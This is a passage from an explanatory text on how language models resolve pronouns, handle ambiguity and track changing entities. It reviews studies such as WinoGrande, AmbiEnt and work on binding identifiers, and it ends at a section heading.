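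Readers also use grammar to interpret pronouns. Kocijan and colleagues give the example "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence". Readers generally take "they" to be the demonstrators here, but they take it to be the council in Winograd's active sentence, which describes the same event. Since the same knowledge about councils and protests applies to both sentences, the grammatical construction must be leading readers to favour the subject. A program with perfect common sense but no knowledge of English usage would wrongly choose the council in the passive sentence.

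### Both halves of a pair

Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues built the system that reached 90.1%. They had trained it on their own, much larger collection, *WinoGrande* (2019), which has about 44,000 items written by paid online workers, with a blank in place of the pronoun. An algorithm filtered out items that a machine could solve from regularities in the data. According to *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025), people scored 94% on WinoGrande, and the best model at its release scored 79.1%. OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. Kocijan and colleagues point out a drawback of the collection's scale, which is that many of the items break the rules Levesque set for a good pair.

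In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) scored such tests more strictly, giving a model credit for a pair only if it answered both sentences correctly. This lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. They also deleted the two nouns in one version, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and kept only "because it is too large" in another. The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. The table shows results for RoBERTa after training on WinoGrande.

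| What RoBERTa received | Sentences right (%) | Pairs right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd set, full sentences | 89.7 | 79.4 |
| Winograd set, nouns deleted | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Winograd set, only the part with the pronoun | 64.9 | 33.9 |
| WinoGrande, full sentences | 71.5 | 58.5 |
| WinoGrande, nouns deleted | 53.1 | 31.1 |
| WinoGrande, only the part with the pronoun | 53.1 | 22.3 |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 |

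The ten-point fall on the full Winograd sentences is less serious than it looks. The set has 136 complete pairs, and the percentages work out to 28 wrong sentences and 28 failed pairs, so RoBERTa got exactly one sentence wrong in each failed pair. It gave the same answer to both sentences, which means the changed word didn't affect its choice. Relying on a shortcut would produce this result, but so would lacking the relevant fact. RoBERTa still solved 108 pairs, while guessing would have solved about 34.

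The scores on the damaged sentences are more troubling, because on the Winograd set they are well above chance, so something other than the full meaning of the sentence was helping. Elazar and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had memorised the trophy example, since it is common on the web and the model solved it even from fragments. They assume that people couldn't solve the fragments, but they didn't test this, and it seems doubtful for one version of the trophy sentence. If people were told that something "doesn't fit into" something else "because it is too large", and that the answer is a trophy or a suitcase, most would guess the trophy, because things go into suitcases.

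Elazar and colleagues then tested models that had no training on such items. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun, hid the changed word, as in "because the trophy is too ___", and compared the probabilities the models gave to "large" and "small". The largest version of ALBERT, another relative of BERT, completed 57.6% of the Winograd pairs correctly but only 20.8% of the WinoGrande pairs. The larger RoBERTa completed 47.8% and 12.5%, respectively.

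A model can score below 25% on pairs without doing worse than chance on individual sentences. If it always picks the more common of the two words, it gets half the sentences right but no pairs. Elazar and colleagues take the WinoGrande results as evidence that these models learned little common sense from ordinary text and owed most of their success to training on thousands of similar items. For example, one WinoGrande training item requires knowing that a steel building is harder than a wooden one, and a similar Winograd item requires knowing whether a steel ball or a table would give way. This explanation is plausible for WinoGrande but fits the older Winograd set less well, because ALBERT still solved 54.8% of pairs there after the sentences with helpful associations were removed.

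### Moving the blank to the end

If a model resolves a reference from the meaning of a sentence, rewording the sentence shouldn't matter much. Gevers and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the 1,267 items in WinoGrande's validation set. Five language models proposed paraphrases, and the researchers picked the best for each item and corrected 433 by hand. They discarded 82 items that were already flawed and left 22 doubtful ones out of the experiments. Three people then checked a sample of 100 paraphrases for grammar and the position of the blank, and all three accepted 85.

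Every paraphrase ends with the blank. "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too big" might become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and the thing that is too big is the ___". The new position suits left-to-right models, which can't use the words after a blank to fill it. The usual way around this is to put each option in the blank and compare how probable the model finds the words that follow:

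score(option) = log P(next word) + log P(word after that) + ...

where each probability takes into account everything before that word, including the option. With the trophy, this compares the probability of "is too big" after "because the trophy" and after "because the suitcase". In the paraphrases nothing follows the blank, so Gevers and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options themselves.

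All ten models in their main comparison scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower on the paraphrases. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70%, and the smallest from 69% to 58%. The researchers also sorted the items by the kind of knowledge they require (physical, social, numerical, temporal or spatial), and Llama 2 and Gemma 2 lost accuracy on all five kinds. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2's score of 66% on the original items looks unreliable, possibly because something went wrong when the researchers ran the model. It is lower than the 9-billion version's score, and the developer had reported 83.7%.

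Gevers and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande overstates how well models reason, but they changed the scoring along with the wording. The original method scores the same words for both options, while the new one scores different words, and a common word like "suitcase" may start with a higher probability than a rarer one like "trophy" regardless of the sentence. A name split into several pieces is also at a disadvantage, because each extra piece lowers its total score. Both effects would pull accuracy towards 50% even if a model resolved the reference just as well as before.

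Gevers and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring could explain the drop, but they consider their scoring better because it depends only on the context before the blank. A researcher could separate the two causes by rewording the items but keeping the blank in the middle, so that the old scoring still applies. Subtracting each noun's probability in a neutral sentence could also separate them.

### How much of it is memory?

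Models train on web text, which now includes many of the test sentences. Gevers and colleagues report that 58.2% of the Winograd items appear in RedPajama, a large public training collection, and around 30% appear in another, the Pile.

WinoGrande has leaked much less. A search of the same two collections for complete validation items found none in the Pile and 22 in RedPajama, all quoted in academic papers. The first Llama models, whose training data RedPajama imitates, didn't do significantly better on those 22 items than on the rest. With so few items, though, only a large advantage would have been detectable, and for one model size the result came close to significance (p = 0.054). The Pythia models are a clearer test because they trained on the Pile, where the search found no complete items to memorise. As they grew from 1 to 12 billion parameters, their score on the original items rose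 from 54% to 63%, while their score on the paraphrases stayed at 52% or 53%.

The researchers also paraphrased 100 sentences from the Winograd set and 100 from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers were never published. The following comparison averages the ten models' scores.

| Items | Original wording (%) | Paraphrased (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, validation items | 68.7 | 59.4 | 9.3 |
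| WinoGrande, test items with unpublished answers | 67.9 | 58.5 | 9.4 |
| Winograd set, widely copied online | 81.9 | 58.0 | 23.9 |

The two WinoGrande drops are almost identical, so memorised answers are unlikely to have caused them. The drop on the Winograd set is about 14 points larger, and after paraphrasing the models do no better there than on WinoGrande. Memorisation would produce this pattern. The paraphrases may also have broken associations that the models were using, since the Winograd fragments contained more that RoBERTa could exploit than WinoGrande's did. With 100 items, a single model's score can easily be off by several points, but all ten models drop by at least 18 points on the Winograd set.

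These are all open models from 2024 or earlier, and they are far weaker than current chat assistants. The 9-point drop is therefore not an estimate for newer models, which might handle both wordings equally well.

### When both readings are reasonable

Even the trophy sentence has a second reading. Levesque and colleagues noted in a footnote that "fit" can mean fitting closely, the way a shoe fits a foot, and in that sense a small trophy doesn't fit a big suitcase. They dismissed this reading as too far-fetched for ordinary readers to think of, but they rejected sentences whose second reading was plausible, such as "Frank was pleased when Bill said that he was the winner of the competition". Frank could be pleased about his own win or about Bill's.

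Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, collected the sort of sentence that Levesque and colleagues threw out. Their test, AmbiEnt, uses pairs consisting of a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither (which researchers call "neutral"). One item is:

- premise: "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car."
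- hypothesis: "The cat was not hit by a car."

If "I'm afraid" means "I'm worried", the speaker doesn't know what happened to the cat, and the answer is neutral. If it means "I'm sorry to tell you", the cat was hit, and the hypothesis contradicts the premise. AmbiEnt records both answers, along with a rewritten premise for each. Of its 1,645 items, 35% are ambiguous. Linguistics students labelled most of them, and the researchers checked the labels.

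When nine online workers had to choose one answer for the cat example, seven chose neutral and two did not. All nine agreed on the answer for each of the two rewritten premises. Across the ambiguous items, agreement rose from a kappa of 0.12 to 0.67 once the sentences were unambiguous. Annotators disagreed here mostly because the sentences were ambiguous, whereas disagreement in dictionary-sense tests sometimes revealed a wrong label.

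### Three tests on models up to GPT-4

In their first test, Liu and colleagues showed models four worked examples and asked them to write out the possible readings and the answer that goes with each. Three workers judged each response. GPT-4, the best model, was right on 32% of 50 items, ChatGPT on 18%, and the other four on 10% or less. By the same standard, workers approved 89.7% of the readings in AmbiEnt. Two linguists had written those readings and a third person had revised them, so the 89.7% doesn't measure how well one person would list the readings unaided.

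The 32% may also be too high. For "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", ChatGPT repeated the sentence and added "and therefore does follow his dreams" for one reading and "does not" for the other. The first addition forces the reading in which he ignores the advice in order to follow his dreams, and the second forces the reading in which his mother advised him to follow them. But the response doesn't identify what is ambiguous, and a model could produce the same kind of response by adding the hypothesis and its negation to any sentence.

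The models then judged whether four statements about each reading were true: that the sentence may mean it, doesn't necessarily mean it, cannot mean it, and can only mean it. The first two are true and the last two are false. GPT-4 answered 63% correctly, and got all four right for only 2.5% of readings, below the 6.25% expected from guessing. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it agreed that the sentence could mean either one, and also that it could *only* mean each one. A tendency to answer "true" would cause this contradiction, so some of these errors may come from the form of the question, and its score may understate how many readings GPT-4 recognised.

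The remaining test doesn't involve questions. A model that allows for both readings of the cat sentence should expect text that continues either of them. Liu and colleagues had each model write 100 continuations of a rewritten premise, then measured how much less probable those continuations were after the ambiguous original:

average of [log P(continuation | rewritten premise) − log P(continuation | original)]

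This estimates the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. For comparison they did the same with a sentence in which another noun of the same category replaced one of the originals, as if a dog had been hit by the car. A model passed an item if the original sentence was a better guide to the continuations of every true reading than to those of the altered sentence. FLAN-T5, a Google model, passed 81% of items, compared with 33% for guessing. It had got none of the 50 items right when it had to write out the readings. (OpenAI didn't release the probabilities needed to test ChatGPT and GPT-4.)

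The comparison is too easy to show that FLAN-T5 keeps both readings available but can't put them into words. A model could often pass by staying on topic, because text about a dog is improbable after a sentence about a cat, however the model interprets "I'm afraid". A better comparison would keep all the nouns and change the sentence to something the original can't mean, such as "I'm glad the cat was hit by a car".

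These results are dated, since GPT-4 is several generations behind the models that score around 95% at choosing dictionary senses. Those newer models may also do much better on AmbiEnt, but their dictionary-sense scores don't establish this, because that test requires only one sense per word. Liu and colleagues suspected that larger models might do worse, because they may fit the common reading so closely that they lose the rare one. Navigli cites this hypothesis among research findings, but Liu and colleagues' experiments didn't test it.

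### What a speaker implies

"Some of the guests left" is literally true even if all of them left. But a listener will usually conclude that some stayed, because a speaker who knew that everyone had gone would normally have said "all". Linguists call such a conclusion an implicature. A speaker can cancel an implicature, but not the literal meaning, without contradiction: "Some of the guests left. In fact, they all did."

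An item in the style of AmbiEnt could pair "Some of the guests left" with the hypothesis "Not all of the guests left". The answer is neutral on the literal reading, but the hypothesis follows on the usual one. AmbiEnt includes several kinds of implicature. For example, "When I was young, I was obsessed" suggests that the speaker no longer is. In a sample of AmbiEnt's ambiguous items, nearly 45% were ambiguous about what a speaker would be doing in saying the sentence, as in the cat example, compared with 20% that were ambiguous about the meaning of a single word. The GPT-4 scores above combine all types of ambiguity, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-4 did worse on implied meaning than on ambiguous words like "bank".

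Implicature also lets a speaker mislead without saying anything false. Liu and colleagues discuss the political claim "When President Obama was elected, the market crashed", which literally means only that the two events happened at the same time but suggests that the election caused the crash. To find such claims automatically, they had one model paraphrase each claim five times. A second model, trained to give more than one answer where appropriate, then compared each paraphrase with the original. Because a paraphrase often keeps only one of the original's readings, they counted a claim as ambiguous if the second model gave several answers for any of the five. This method flagged 88.8% of the claims that fact-checkers had criticised as ambiguous, though a program that flagged almost every claim would also catch most of these. Only 12.4% of the claims it flagged had been criticised in this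 way, but some of the others were ambiguous in ways that the fact-checkers hadn't mentioned.

### Choosing a reading, noticing another, and asking

Winograd items test whether a model selects the most likely reading of a sentence, while AmbiEnt tests whether it recognises that a sentence has more than one. A model can often select the right reading without recognising the others, just as someone who has never noticed that "I'm afraid" has two uses may still interpret it correctly every time. High scores on WinoGrande therefore don't show that a model would anticipate a misunderstanding.

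In conversation there is also the option of asking what the speaker meant. This is sensible only when the doubt is large enough to matter. Let p be the probability of the likeliest reading, C the cost of acting on the wrong one, and c the cost of asking. A question is worth asking when

(1 − p) × C > c

Suppose that on a Monday someone asks an assistant to book a room for "next Friday", and there is an 80% chance that they mean the Friday of the same week. If a wrong booking takes an hour to fix and a question takes a minute, guessing would waste 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If the likelier reading had a 99.9% chance of being right, as it might in the trophy example, guessing would waste about four seconds on average, and the question would only be annoying.

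A model that responds without a clarifying question may still have detected the other reading. It may have given that reading too low a probability to prompt a question, or its training may have discouraged questions. Developers adjust chat models using people's ratings of their responses. If raters prefer immediate answers over clarifying questions, the model will produce fewer of them, even if its ability to distinguish the readings hasn't changed. Training can also have the opposite effect, since a model that has learned to open with "Could you clarify what you mean?" will seem sensitive to ambiguity even where there is none.

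To tell comprehension from habit, a researcher could give a model the same ambiguous request twice, such as a booking for "next Friday", once with an instruction to list what it might mean and once with an instruction to carry it out. If the model lists both Fridays but books one without asking, it has recognised the ambiguity, so something else must explain why it didn't ask. If it asks for clarification even when the request says "Friday the 12th", it is asking out of habit. If it asks about a booking that can't be cancelled but not about one that can, its questions depend on the consequences of a mistake as well as on the wording.

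## Keeping track of things as a text changes them

A text can change the facts it has already given, as this one does:

"The apple is in Box A. The key is in Box B. Move the key to Box A. What is in Box A?"

The answer is the apple and the key, but no single sentence says so. A reader has to connect each thing with its place, which researchers call binding, and change the connection when something moves. (In a story, a character who missed the move may also go on believing that the key is in Box B.)

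A model could get the answer in two ways. It could keep a running record of the scene, so that after the third sentence its vectors already encode that Box A holds two things and Box B is empty, whatever the question is. Or it could wait for the question and then look back through the text for what has been put in Box A. Both methods give the right answer here, so to find out which one a model uses, we have to look inside it or test it on a text where the two methods give different answers.

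### Reading the contents of a beaker

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for a running record in two models, BART and T5. Both have an encoder, in which each word's vector can draw on the words before and after it, and a decoder, which uses the encoder's vectors to write new text. The researchers trained them further on texts from two small worlds. In Alchemy, a text lists what is in each of seven beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green"), then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix. In TextWorld, a player explores rooms, opens chests and picks things up.

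For Alchemy, they averaged the vectors of the words in a beaker's opening description and trained a linear probe to read the beaker's *final* contents from that average. With the boxes, this would mean using the vectors for "The key is in Box B" to read that Box B ends up empty. This would be impossible in a left-to-right model, because those vectors can't depend on the later "Move the key".

| Correct (%) | Alchemy, one beaker | Alchemy, all beakers | TextWorld, one object or pair | TextWorld, whole scene |
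|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Always answering "no change" | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Always giving the most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

Most of the advantage over the untrained network came from the models' general training. Without further training on Alchemy, T5's vectors still gave 74.1% accuracy for single beakers.

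The researchers then edited the vectors. They took two texts with the same opening, one ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the other with an instruction to drain the second. They copied the vectors for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first. If the vectors record what is in each beaker, the decoder should now treat both as empty and stop generating instructions to pour from them. The share of T5's next instructions that were compatible with both beakers being empty rose from at most 38% before the edit to 75% after it. For BART, it rose from at most 20% to 58%.

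Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, found a serious weakness in the probing result. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beakers the probe had to read still had their original contents. Many others ended up empty, which could be predicted from the word "drain" without knowing what they held before. These two easy cases made up 87.6% of the data, and the probe got 86.8% of them right. On the other 12.4%, where the answer depended on combining the opening with the instructions, it got 3.1% right.

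The edit has a similar problem, because the imported vectors always came from a text in which someone had just drained that beaker. The vectors may have encoded the word "drain" rather than the beaker's contents. Copying in vectors for a beaker that had gone from three units to one would be a better test.

The 3.1% doesn't prove that BART and T5 tracked nothing. Alchemy also requires arithmetic and some knowledge of how colours mix, and a linear probe on one stretch of text can miss what a model encodes elsewhere. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the editing result tentative evidence for an approximate record of the situation, which seems about right. Li, Nye and Andreas pointed out that their best probe recovered only about half of some very simple scenes, and that they hadn't shown whether a model's mistakes come from mistakes in its record.

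### Boxes that change and boxes that don't

Kim and Schuster designed a task without these shortcuts, and the example with the apple and the key is a small version of it. Each of seven boxes holds up to three everyday objects. Up to 12 instructions put objects in, take them out or move them, and after each instruction the model has to complete "Box 0 contains", "Box 1 contains" and so on. An answer is correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. None of the instructions is simply to empty a box, and the objects, such as books and rocks, could be in any box.

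Scoring changed and unchanged boxes separately was important because a model that only repeats the opening description will still be right about the unchanged boxes. If only Boxes A and B out of seven have changed, its output will wrongly put the apple in Box A and the key in Box B, but it will be right about the other five.

Two versions of Flan-T5, with 250 million and 3 billion parameters, behaved this way. They were nearly always right about unchanged boxes and nearly always wrong about changed ones. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, also mostly repeated the opening description, and did even that less accurately when other instructions came in between. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that picks objects at random from the sentences mentioning the box. After seven changes to a box, it still named the exact contents more than a quarter of the time. GPT-4 was considerably more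 accurate, but its accuracy also fell with each change.

Kim and Schuster compared six OpenAI models to find out what GPT-3.5 had that GPT-3 lacked. The three trained on large amounts of program code as well as text did better than the three trained mainly on text. One of the successful models wasn't trained on human feedback, so feedback couldn't explain the difference. Training on code could plausibly help, because predicting the next line of a program often requires knowing the current value of a variable. But OpenAI hadn't published the size of the newer models or the details of their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of code.

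*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) extended the comparison to families of open models and found the same advantage from training on code. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on arithmetic also made it better at identifying what was in a box.

A more recent study, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), disputes that code is necessary. It tested models on ordinary narratives and found tracking in models with under a billion parameters, whereas earlier work had suggested that tracking required at least 7 billion parameters and enormous amounts of code. It argues that "Put the watch into Box 1" resembles a line of a program, so code may help with this format more than with following a story. Small models beat people,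 who were far from perfect on the narratives, but this result means less if people couldn't reread the story, since a transformer can always look back at the text.

Smaller models can also learn the box task if they are trained on it. A pretrained T5 model became almost perfect after this training, while one that started from random weights mostly answered that the box was empty. When the training examples had no more than two instructions, the pretrained T5 still got over 45% right on longer sequences. But when the test also used different wording from the training ("Pick up the furby in Container A and place it into Container C"), it no longer beat the random baseline.

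### Markers shared by a thing and its place

Before a model can move the key, it has to connect the key with Box B and not with Box A. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that it uses binding identifiers, a kind of matching tag. On the first two sentences about the boxes, the mechanism would work as follows:

1. The model adds a marker for "pair 1" to its vectors for "apple" and "Box A".
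2. It adds a marker for "pair 2" to its vectors for "key" and "Box B".
3. When asked what is in Box B, it finds the marker on "Box B" and looks for the thing with the matching one.

In symbols, the vector for the thing in pair k is

vector = f(thing) + b(k)

where f(thing) encodes which thing it is and b(k) is the marker. (Things and places have markers of different forms, but they match in pairs.) Earlier, adding vectors failed to preserve who bit whom, because one vector had to hold the whole sentence. Here each word keeps its own vector, so addition is enough.

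Feng and Steinhardt tested this mostly on a 30-billion-parameter Llama model. A typical text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city, and ends with a question about where one of them lives. They estimated b(2) − b(1) by averaging the vectors from many texts, so that the names and countries cancelled out. Adding this difference to the first vector and subtracting it from the second swaps the markers without changing the names or countries.

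| What they exchanged | Right about the first person (%) | Right about the second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 | 100 |
| The countries' markers | 0 | 3 |
| The people's markers | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 97 | 99 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 97–98 | 100 |

Damage to the vectors would have produced a score of around 50%, because there were only two possible answers. A score near zero means that the model almost always gave the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of markers restored the right answers, as expected if the markers only have to match. So, at least on these texts, the model uses the markers to encode which city goes with which person, and it uses that pairing to answer.

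Markers from one kind of text can work in another. In a test with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the markers with ones estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with markers from texts about fruits, 71% with markers from texts about coloured shapes and 47% with markers from short biographies, compared with 88% for the original task's own markers and 31% for random vectors. Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering format in which the model used a different mechanism.

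The markers also don't depend on a word's exact position. When the researchers swapped the positions of two vectors, the answers hardly changed. The markers seem to depend instead on the key and Box B being the second pair to appear.

### Position, associated word and direct pointer

A text with two or three pairs is easy. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of 20 and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer. Asked what is in Box B, a model could use

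- *position*: Box B was in the second pair, so return the thing from the second pair.
- *the associated word*: find the thing whose vector contains a record of "Box B".
- *a direct pointer*: follow a reference to "key" itself, which the model stored earlier.

The direct pointer is useful because these models process text from left to right. In "The key is in Box B", "key" comes before "Box B", so the model can't record the box in the vector for "key". It can instead store a reference to "key" in the vector for "Box B" and retrieve that reference when it processes the question.

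To tell the three apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts for activation patching. A version with boxes would be:

| Order of the pairs | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple in Box A | apple in Box B |
| 2 | key in Box B | pen in Box A |
| 3 | pen in Box C | key in Box C |
| 4 | coin in Box D | coin in Box D |
| Question | What is in Box D? | What is in Box A? |

The researchers copied the vector of the question's last word from the second text into the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. If the vector encodes "second pair", the model will answer "key". If it encodes "Box A", the model will answer "apple", and if it points to the pen, the model will answer "pen". If copying the vector has no effect, the answer will stay "coin".

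They ran this on nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Position largely determined the answers for the first and last pairs in a list, but it explained only about 20% of the answers for pairs in the middle. There, the associated word and the direct pointer explained many of the answers. The pointer mattered more when the answer came first in its sentence, as "key" does. In many of the other answers, the models named something from a pair near the one that position indicated, so their representation of position had become imprecise.

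The researchers tested whether the vector held a pointer to "pen" or the answer "pen" itself, already retrieved. They used a second text whose answer didn't occur in the first. Copying the vector from the second text into the first at the same layer did not make the model give that answer, because the pointer had nothing to point to. Copying it one layer later did, so by then the vector contained the answer.

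They also wrote a formula for how strongly each item i competes to be the answer:

score(i) = [a bell curve centred on the position] + [a bonus if i goes with the associated word] + [a bonus if the pointer leads to i]

The bell curve is narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, this formula scored 0.95 against a small Gemma model. Position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than treating all 20 items as equally likely (0.50). The 0.95 score compares predictions averaged over many texts, and only among the 20 listed items, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

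When the researchers put filler sentences between the pairs, up to about 10,000 word pieces in total, the associated word had less influence and the information about position became even less precise, especially in the first half of the text. They suggest this may be why models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

### When the key moves

In these texts, nothing changes after it is stated. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the full box task in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, mainly using CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on code. They first asked whether the model keeps a running record of all the boxes.

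Tang and colleagues ended the input with, for instance, "Box A contains the", and probed the vector for the final "the". One set of probes predicted which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, with chance at about 12%. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box named at the end of the input, and these were right almost 90% of the time, with chance at 50%. So the vector held the contents of that box but not a usable record of what was in the others. Tang and colleagues also found no sign that the model works through the instructions one after another from layer to layer. It seems to collect all the relevant information at once, when it reaches the sentence it has to complete.

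For a sentence like "Put the watch into Box A", the lookup resembles the one that *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* had studied in boxes that never change. It passes through four groups of attention heads:

1. In the early layers, at the words "Box A" in the instruction, heads record where the object is.
2. In the middle layers, at "Box A" in the question, heads look back to the earlier "Box A" and pick up that location.
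3. Other heads carry the location to the last word.
4. In the later layers, heads go to the location and make "watch" more probable.

Removing something works differently, and less well. If the text says "Remove the key from Box B", CodeLlama attaches a tag to the word "key" that makes it a less probable answer. The tag should apply only to Box B, but it applies to every box. A probe could read the removal from both the object's vector and the box's vector. Erasing that information from the object's vector brought the removed object back into the answer, while erasing it from the box's vector changed nothing.

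Kim and Schuster's task can't reveal this flaw, because it never has two objects of the same kind, so removing the key everywhere gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which removing it everywhere would give the wrong answer, and wrote 300 texts for each.

| Situation, with an example | CodeLlama 13B wrongly leaves out the object (%) | Llama 3.1 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
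| The object isn't in the box named: the key is in Box B; "Remove the key from Box A"; what is in Box B? | 84 | 49 |
| Two boxes each have one: there is a key in both; "Remove the key from Box B"; what is in Box A? | 56 | 27 |
| The object comes back: "Remove the key from Box B. Put the key in Box A"; what is in Box A? | 62 | 1 |

In the first situation, the instruction is impossible to follow, and a person might also wonder whether the writer had mixed up the boxes. The other two situations are fairer. Erasing the tag fixed about three quarters of CodeLlama's failures when there were two keys, but only a quarter when the key came back, probably because the model then also has to identify which instruction came last.

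Given "Move the key to Box A", the model performs both operations, tagging the key as removed and connecting it with Box A. If the removal tag applies everywhere, something must outweigh it for the model to answer "the apple and the key". Tang and colleagues haven't worked out the full mechanism.

### Many changes in a row

In the box task, each instruction names the object it moves, so a model can often answer by searching for names. An instruction like "Swap the contents of Box A and Box B" doesn't name the objects. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers, some of which had already been trained on text, on an abstract version of such problems. The model reads a series of rearrangements and gives the final order of the objects. The task is fairly general because many other tracking problems can be translated into rearrangements of five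 or more objects.

Following the instructions one at a time would take one layer per instruction, because each update needs the result of the previous one. The models instead combined neighbouring instructions, which took fewer layers. Suppose the boxes hold an apple (A), a key (B) and a pen (C), and the instructions are to swap A and B, then B and C, then A and B again, then B and C again.

- One layer combines the first two instructions into a single rule: A's contents go to C, B's to A, and C's to B. It combines the last two into the same rule.
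- The next layer applies the rule twice: A's contents go to B, B's to C, and C's to A.

The apple is therefore in Box B, the key in Box C and the pen in Box A. Each layer doubles the number of instructions covered, so eight instructions take three layers and a thousand take about ten.

Some models also used a shortcut based on whether the final order of the objects takes an odd or even number of swaps to reach. A model can work this out from the whole series in a few layers, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders when there are five objects. The model then finds the right order among the rest by combining instructions as before, though this variant was less reliable on long series. The method a model learned varied between training runs, but a preliminary training task could influence it.

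Their main evidence comes from patching. They changed the first instruction, copied in the vectors from the original run for the opening stretch of text, and measured how fully the original answer returned, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If a model combines neighbours, the stretch they must copy should double in length with each layer. If it uses the odd-or-even shortcut, copying this stretch should restore only about half the effect on average. The models showed one pattern or the other, and Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of step-by-step updating.

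So even models that solved a task with no names to search for did not keep a record of the scene after each instruction. Their middle layers held rules about how contents move, and the current scene can be worked out only by applying those rules to the opening scene. Tang and colleagues think CodeLlama doesn't form even these rules because the box task names every object. The difference could also come from training, since Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models on the task, while CodeLlama was trained only on ordinary text and code.

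### A model of the scene, or a set of lookups?

Li, Nye and Andreas wrote partly in response to the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who had argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They concluded that BART and T5 have models of the situations they read about, in the narrow sense that researchers can query and edit those models. The later work makes it harder to say this of left-to-right language models, because when CodeLlama reaches the question, it has something closer to an indexed copy of the text than to a record of what each of the seven boxes contains.

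An indexed text is still much more than a list of words. The model has connected the key with Box B, and swapping the markers changes its answers as predicted. Looking things up when asked is also a sensible strategy for a system that can consult every earlier word. Kim and Schuster doubt that people could keep seven boxes in mind, but report that they had no trouble themselves when they could reread the description. Their rereading doesn't imply that they failed to understand it.

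Errors after many updates are weak evidence for either a running record or a lookup. If a model kept a running record and made each update correctly 90% of the time, the record would be right after seven updates only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). A lookup that has to reconcile seven instructions would also get worse as they accumulate. Vaguer answers about boxes in the middle of a long list are slightly better evidence for lookups, because there is no obvious reason for a record organised by box to depend on the order in which the text introduced the boxes. But people also remember the beginning and end of a list best.

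The key that vanishes from both boxes is stronger evidence, because Tang and colleagues predicted this error from the mechanism before testing for it, and a model with an accurate picture of the scene would not make it. But when the key came back, the larger Llama model left it out only 1% of the time, compared with 62% for CodeLlama. Either the Llama model has a better way of ordering the instructions or its removal tags are easier to override. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than current chat assistants, so the failure rates may no longer apply to the best systems.

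Instructions that don't name the objects are probably the best behavioural test, because a model can't pass it by searching for the objects' names. When Kim and Schuster added "Move the contents of Box B to Box A" to their task, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly towards the random baseline as the changes accumulated. GPT-4 again did considerably better.

Models can also avoid the problem by writing down intermediate results. Rezaee and Camacho-Collados (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested three tracking tasks and found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could do them, especially when they reasoned in writing before answering. Models from the previous generation understood the tasks and managed the first steps, but often failed after a certain number of steps. A model that writes "Box A: apple, key. Box B: empty" after each instruction keeps a running record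 in its text. At the next instruction, it has to look back only one line. This also helps with another weakness, since Tang and colleagues found that the tag on a box's vector fades as instructions accumulate.

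## Goals in the text and words planned ahead

In a story, a key usually moves because somebody wants to move it. Suppose Dan walks round to the back of a house with a crowbar and tries the window, but it won't open. When a police car turns into the street, we expect him to hide if we read earlier that he had watched the family leave for their holiday, but to wave and explain if we read that he lives there and has lost his keys.

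The text doesn't state Dan's aim, but readers must infer it to understand what is going on. A model that predicts both continuations well must distinguish the two aims somehow, just as it must distinguish the two senses of "bank". But the model doesn't share Dan's aim. Nothing changes for the model if he gets in, and it will write an ending in which the police arrest him if prompted to.

When a model represents a character's goal, people can mistake this for the model having a goal of its own. They can make the same mistake when a model plans a word long before writing it, as some models do when they write rhymes.

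### Why predicting text rewards guessing at its writer

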